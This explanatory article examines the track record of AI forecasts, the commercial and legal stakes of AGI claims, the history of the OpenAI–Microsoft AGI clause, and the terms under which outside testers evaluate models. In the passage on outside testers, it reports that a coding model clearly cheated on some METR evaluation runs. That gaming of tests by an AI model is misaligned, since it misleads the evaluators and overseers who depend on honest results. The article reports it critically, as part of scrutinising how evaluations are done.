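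Most of the forecasters were followers of the AI Digest, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That enthusiasm doesn't seem to have hurt their accuracy. They predicted FrontierMath's score at the end of 2025 almost exactly, while Todd's August 2025 forecast for a full year later was lower.

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for 2026. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance. When she scored them in August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), she found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. It was far ahead in mathematics, but she found no clear case of an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding. Someone could therefore forecast progress in mathematics perfectly and still be seriously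 wrong about office work if they extrapolated from one to the other.

### The sceptics' record

Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025, but he was wrong about mathematics. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that AI "world-class mathematicians" were likely within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called one such forecast by Schmidt, from July 2025, "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast may have been a few months too early, but it was much more accurate than Marcus's dismissal.

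In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. After trying newer ones two months later, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin finished a video about why experts expected AGI later just when many of those experts were changing their minds.

Forecasters on both sides rarely admit that they were wrong, but Jessica Taylor did. In 2023 she doubted that models would master a type of word puzzle by 2025. She later marked her prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated the models.

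The sceptics have been more accurate about the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

### Do insiders know more, or are they more biased?

People inside AI companies see unreleased models and know what their colleagues are working on, but they also have reasons to make progress sound fast. If their knowledge matters more than this bias, they should forecast more accurately than outsiders; otherwise, nearly all their errors should be overestimates of how fast AI will progress.

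Todd's comparison gives some support to both ideas. Over the 18 months he examined, company leaders usually expected progress a little too early, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Outsiders usually expected it too late, often by a wider margin. But Todd's scoring was informal, and he already thought that AGI might arrive by 2030. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts for 2025 it checked were overestimates. It also points out that people who make bold public forecasts for the near future are more likely to be optimists, so its finding doesn't contradict the surveys.

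Amodei's coding forecast is the clearest evidence of bias, because he had better access to Anthropic's figures than almost anyone. He overestimated how quickly they would rise, then described the current figure too favourably even though he could have looked it up. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" is evidence that companies don't always exaggerate, since a bolder forecast would have been better advertising and also correct.

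A third explanation is self-selection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune that people who are very optimistic about present methods may be more likely to work on them. If so, an AI company's staff would already be more optimistic than outsiders when they were hired. To separate this from the effect of working there, someone would need to survey the same people before they joined and again a few years later.

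Accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Leaders who were only slightly too early about benchmarks could still be decades too early about AGI, especially if the remaining difficulties are in messy work that benchmarks don't measure.

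A fairer comparison would have company staff and outsiders answer the same questions, with probabilities, before anyone knew the results. Redwood Research made a similar request when it asked Anthropic to forecast which engineering tasks AI could do alone over the next 3 to 12 months and how much it would speed up the company's engineers. Redwood also worried that criticising Amodei's incorrect forecast would discourage other executives from making forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, and promised to praise executives who made them.

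## What do companies gain from these claims, and what can hold them to account?

A company that persuades people it has built AGI, or a model as good as an expert, can expect more interest from investors, customers and job applicants. It also risks regulation, lawsuits and disappointed users. OpenAI once had another reason to be careful with the term, because AGI had legal consequences under its contract with Microsoft. The two companies appear to have ended that arrangement in April 2026, about four months before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

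### Money, customers and staff

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres by 2033 but had raised only about $64 billion since its founding. In March, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. In June, it took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that Altman called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter".

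Investors who pay that much for a company with heavy losses are paying for what it might do later. If they believe its models will soon do most office work, the price may look reasonable, so OpenAI's owners gain a good deal when people take talk of AGI seriously.

The talk doesn't seem to have been enough to get OpenAI the money it wanted, however. In September, the month of Astra's launch, the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, which relays a Financial Times report of December 1, weak demand led OpenAI to cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It also postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027. Anthropic, whose chief executive avoids the term AGI, had listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. Its operating loss in the third quarter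 was $567 million, while OpenAI's was reportedly about $13.5 billion. Investors probably cared more about the difference in losses than about the terms either company used.

Nvidia may gain in two ways when people believe in AGI. It sells chips to OpenAI, and Finviz relayed a report that Nvidia was in the final stages of investing $30 billion in the company. If the deal went through as reported, Jensen Huang's declaration that "AGI has arrived" was good for both Nvidia's sales and the value of its stake in OpenAI.

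Forlini notes that companies at the top of test-score rankings also find it easier to win customers and sometimes to hire engineers and researchers. The AGI label may help with recruiting too, since a researcher with several offers might prefer the company that seems closest to AGI, but there is little evidence for this.

### Reasons to say less

A company that announces an extremely capable model gives governments a reason to regulate it. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking. At that level, Axios explains, a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests. But such a warning can also advertise the model's power to customers, even when it is sincere.

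Liability is another reason for caution. If a company calls its model a legal or medical expert, a customer who follows bad advice can quote that claim in court. Users who expect an expert are also angrier about a silly mistake than users who expect a useful program, as OpenAI learned with GPT-5. Exaggeration is probably more tempting than it should be because the headlines appear the same day, while these consequences are uncertain and usually come later.

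### Motives on both sides

A claim can be true even if a company profits from making it. Many drugs, for example, work as their makers say. The profit motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it matters much less once outsiders have checked that evidence, as ARC Prize did with Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. It matters more for a claim like Brockman's, that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, because he offered no test that others could repeat.

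Critics have interests too. Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI over its change from a charity to a business, owns a competitor, xAI. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026), Altman testified at the trial in May 2026 that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI, had launched xAI to compete with it and had tried to hire away its staff. Altman was defending himself, which gave him reason to tell the story this way, but nobody doubts that xAI is a rival.

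Gary Marcus has a newsletter with many sceptical readers. He has also argued for decades that AI needs explicit symbolic reasoning as well as neural networks, and this view would look better if language models stalled. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, co-founded Ndea, a startup trying a different route to AGI. These interests don't make either man right or wrong, and readers can judge Marcus's bet and Chollet's games without trusting their motives.

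### When "AGI" was a term in a contract

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. By that standard, AGI is almost the same thing as an expert in many fields. The standard is also harder to meet than any test he proposed for Astra in 2026.

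OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Once it did, according to VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the new system. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the purpose was to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use. The arrangement gave the board great power over Microsoft, which later committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

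A later agreement made it harder for the board to use that power. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on the undisclosed 2023 contract. Under that contract, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

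The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI couldn't use a declaration of AGI to escape paying them. An internal memo from January 2023, which came up at Musk's trial, projected that Microsoft would get a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. The threshold is a poor definition of intelligence, though, and people often mocked it as one. A system could do every job better than people and still fall short if competition made its services too cheap to earn $100 billion.

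The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research or training models above a certain size, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 in any case. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone.

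This was the only arrangement that would have made a group of outsiders answer yes or no with large sums at stake, but their answer might not have convinced many people. Microsoft's announcement didn't name the experts or explain how the companies would choose them. In a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but it didn't say what the definition was, so the public couldn't read the definition that the panel would have used.

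The terms also affect how much weight to give each side's statements that month. Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, and a verified declaration would have saved his company money. Satya Nadella, who replied that nobody was close, had Microsoft's income and exclusive rights to protect, though he may well have believed what he said. OpenAI never made the formal declaration.

On April 27, the companies changed the deal again. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. GeekWire reported that The Information put that limit at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, both concluded that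 the clause was no longer in force.

| Terms from | Who would decide | What reaching AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would have had no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with a reported $100 billion profit threshold | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | Microsoft would have lost its share of revenue, its exclusivity and its access to research methods |
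| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing that the companies have announced |

Brockman's remarks in September therefore triggered nothing, as he acknowledged at the press briefing. They wouldn't have been enough under the October terms either, because he had given a personal opinion, not a formal declaration, and no panel had examined Astra.

The software newsletter Tech Trenches counted 129 days between the April deal and the briefing, but rightly cautioned that the dates were "a sequence, not a motive". The April deal removed a check on the claim, but it also removed OpenAI's clearest financial reason to make it, since its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. A more ordinary explanation for the change is that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal. The new terms let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company.

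### What the law says about exaggeration

American law is much stricter about measurable claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The case closest to the claim of a "PhD-level expert" involved DoNotPay, which sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the chatbot's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence. Customers could reasonably take "robot lawyer" to mean that the product did a lawyer's job, even if the phrase sounds like a joke.

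In the Workado case, the company had advertised that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that independent tests on general text had found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. According to the agency, the underlying model had been trained mostly on academic writing, so it did poorly on other kinds. Many launch scores could mislead customers in the same way, because they are correct for one kind of task but customers assume they apply to everything.

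The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but the SEC found that it had no such system. In 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by falsely saying that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers overseas had completed almost all of the purchases by hand.

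None of these companies developed frontier models. The most prominent trial of a frontier developer in 2026, Musk's case against OpenAI, was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury did not have to decide how capable OpenAI's models were.

### Why a vague boast is safer than a number

Courts call a vague boast, such as "amazing", "puffery" and usually assume that a reasonable person won't rely on it. A claim of 98% accuracy is different because a buyer can check it. Context can also turn a boast into a factual claim. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was only opinion on its own, but became a misleading factual claim when used with advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with a rival's. The rival still lost because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people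 bought.

"Welcome to the AGI era" would almost certainly count as opinion, since "AGI" has no agreed meaning. Calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is less clearly opinion, because OpenAI printed the phrase above tables comparing Astra with named rivals. Altman's claim that talking to GPT-5 was like talking to an expert "in anything" is roughly comparable to the robot lawyer claim, although "like talking to" makes it less definite. A hallucination rate of 4.2% is a factual claim, and OpenAI would need evidence for it.

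The law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer vague claims, though precise ones are far more useful to everyone else. But opinions aren't completely protected, especially when a company sells shares. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in share-sale documents isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the speaker didn't believe the opinion, or if it was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. For example, if OpenAI said in a prospectus that it believed it had reached AGI, but Astra had done badly at paid work in the company's unpublished tests, investors could argue that it should have disclosed those results. OpenAI hasn't published such a statement.

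A share sale also restricts what a company can say. Before its prospectus is public, the company must be careful not to stir up demand for its shares, though it can usually go on announcing products to customers. Google added a magazine interview with its founders to its prospectus in 2004 because of this restriction. American law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with suitable warnings, but not for those made in a company's first public share sale. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, readers can compare it with what its leaders have said on podcasts, and any claims about AGI that remain after legal review will deserve more attention than those made elsewhere.

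### Outside testers

Legal cases take years, while independent test results can be ready on launch day. But to have results by then, a tester needs access to the model before its release, and the company decides who gets access and on what terms.

METR was unusually open about the terms under which it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. In a note at the top of its report, METR disclosed that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. In principle, this gave OpenAI a veto over what METR published.

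OpenAI doesn't seem to have used that power to remove bad news from the report. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, but found that it fell below an hour in preliminary tests with Codex, OpenAI's harness. METR also counted runs in which the model had clearly cheated as failures; counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours and 50 minutes. The report also warns that AI agents usually do better on software benchmarks than in messy real situations, and mentions agents that solved hard coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

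Readers can see only the testers' reports that companies approve. If a company blocked a report, or a tester softened a finding to keep access to the model, the published record would look much the same. A fair compromise would let companies remove trade secrets and dangerous details but not conclusions, and require testers to say when something had been removed.

In return for accepting OpenAI's terms, METR could study the model's written reasoning and received confidential information and several assurances. These included that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR couldn't verify these assurances and assumed they were true, so trust in its independent estimate still depended partly on what OpenAI had told it.

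Testers can avoid most of these restrictions by waiting for the public release and paying for ordinary access. They can then publish without the company's approval, but they see less of how the model works, and their results arrive after the first headlines. The public needs both kinds of test because early access is better for finding hidden problems and ordinary access is better for checking what customers get.

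### A record of changes

Vincent Sunn Chen's proposal that companies explain any change to a published score would be much easier to adopt than new rules on access. A company could put a short log under its launch post with the old score, the new one, and when and why it changed. It could also list any changes to the model's saved version, harness or reasoning effort. Software companies already keep records like this for their products.

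Even with a log, a company could run a test many times and publish only the best result, unless it also had to list the unpublished runs. But a log would have prevented much of the suspicion about Astra's revised figures, since OpenAI could have explained a change like the one to Sol's hacking score in one line.
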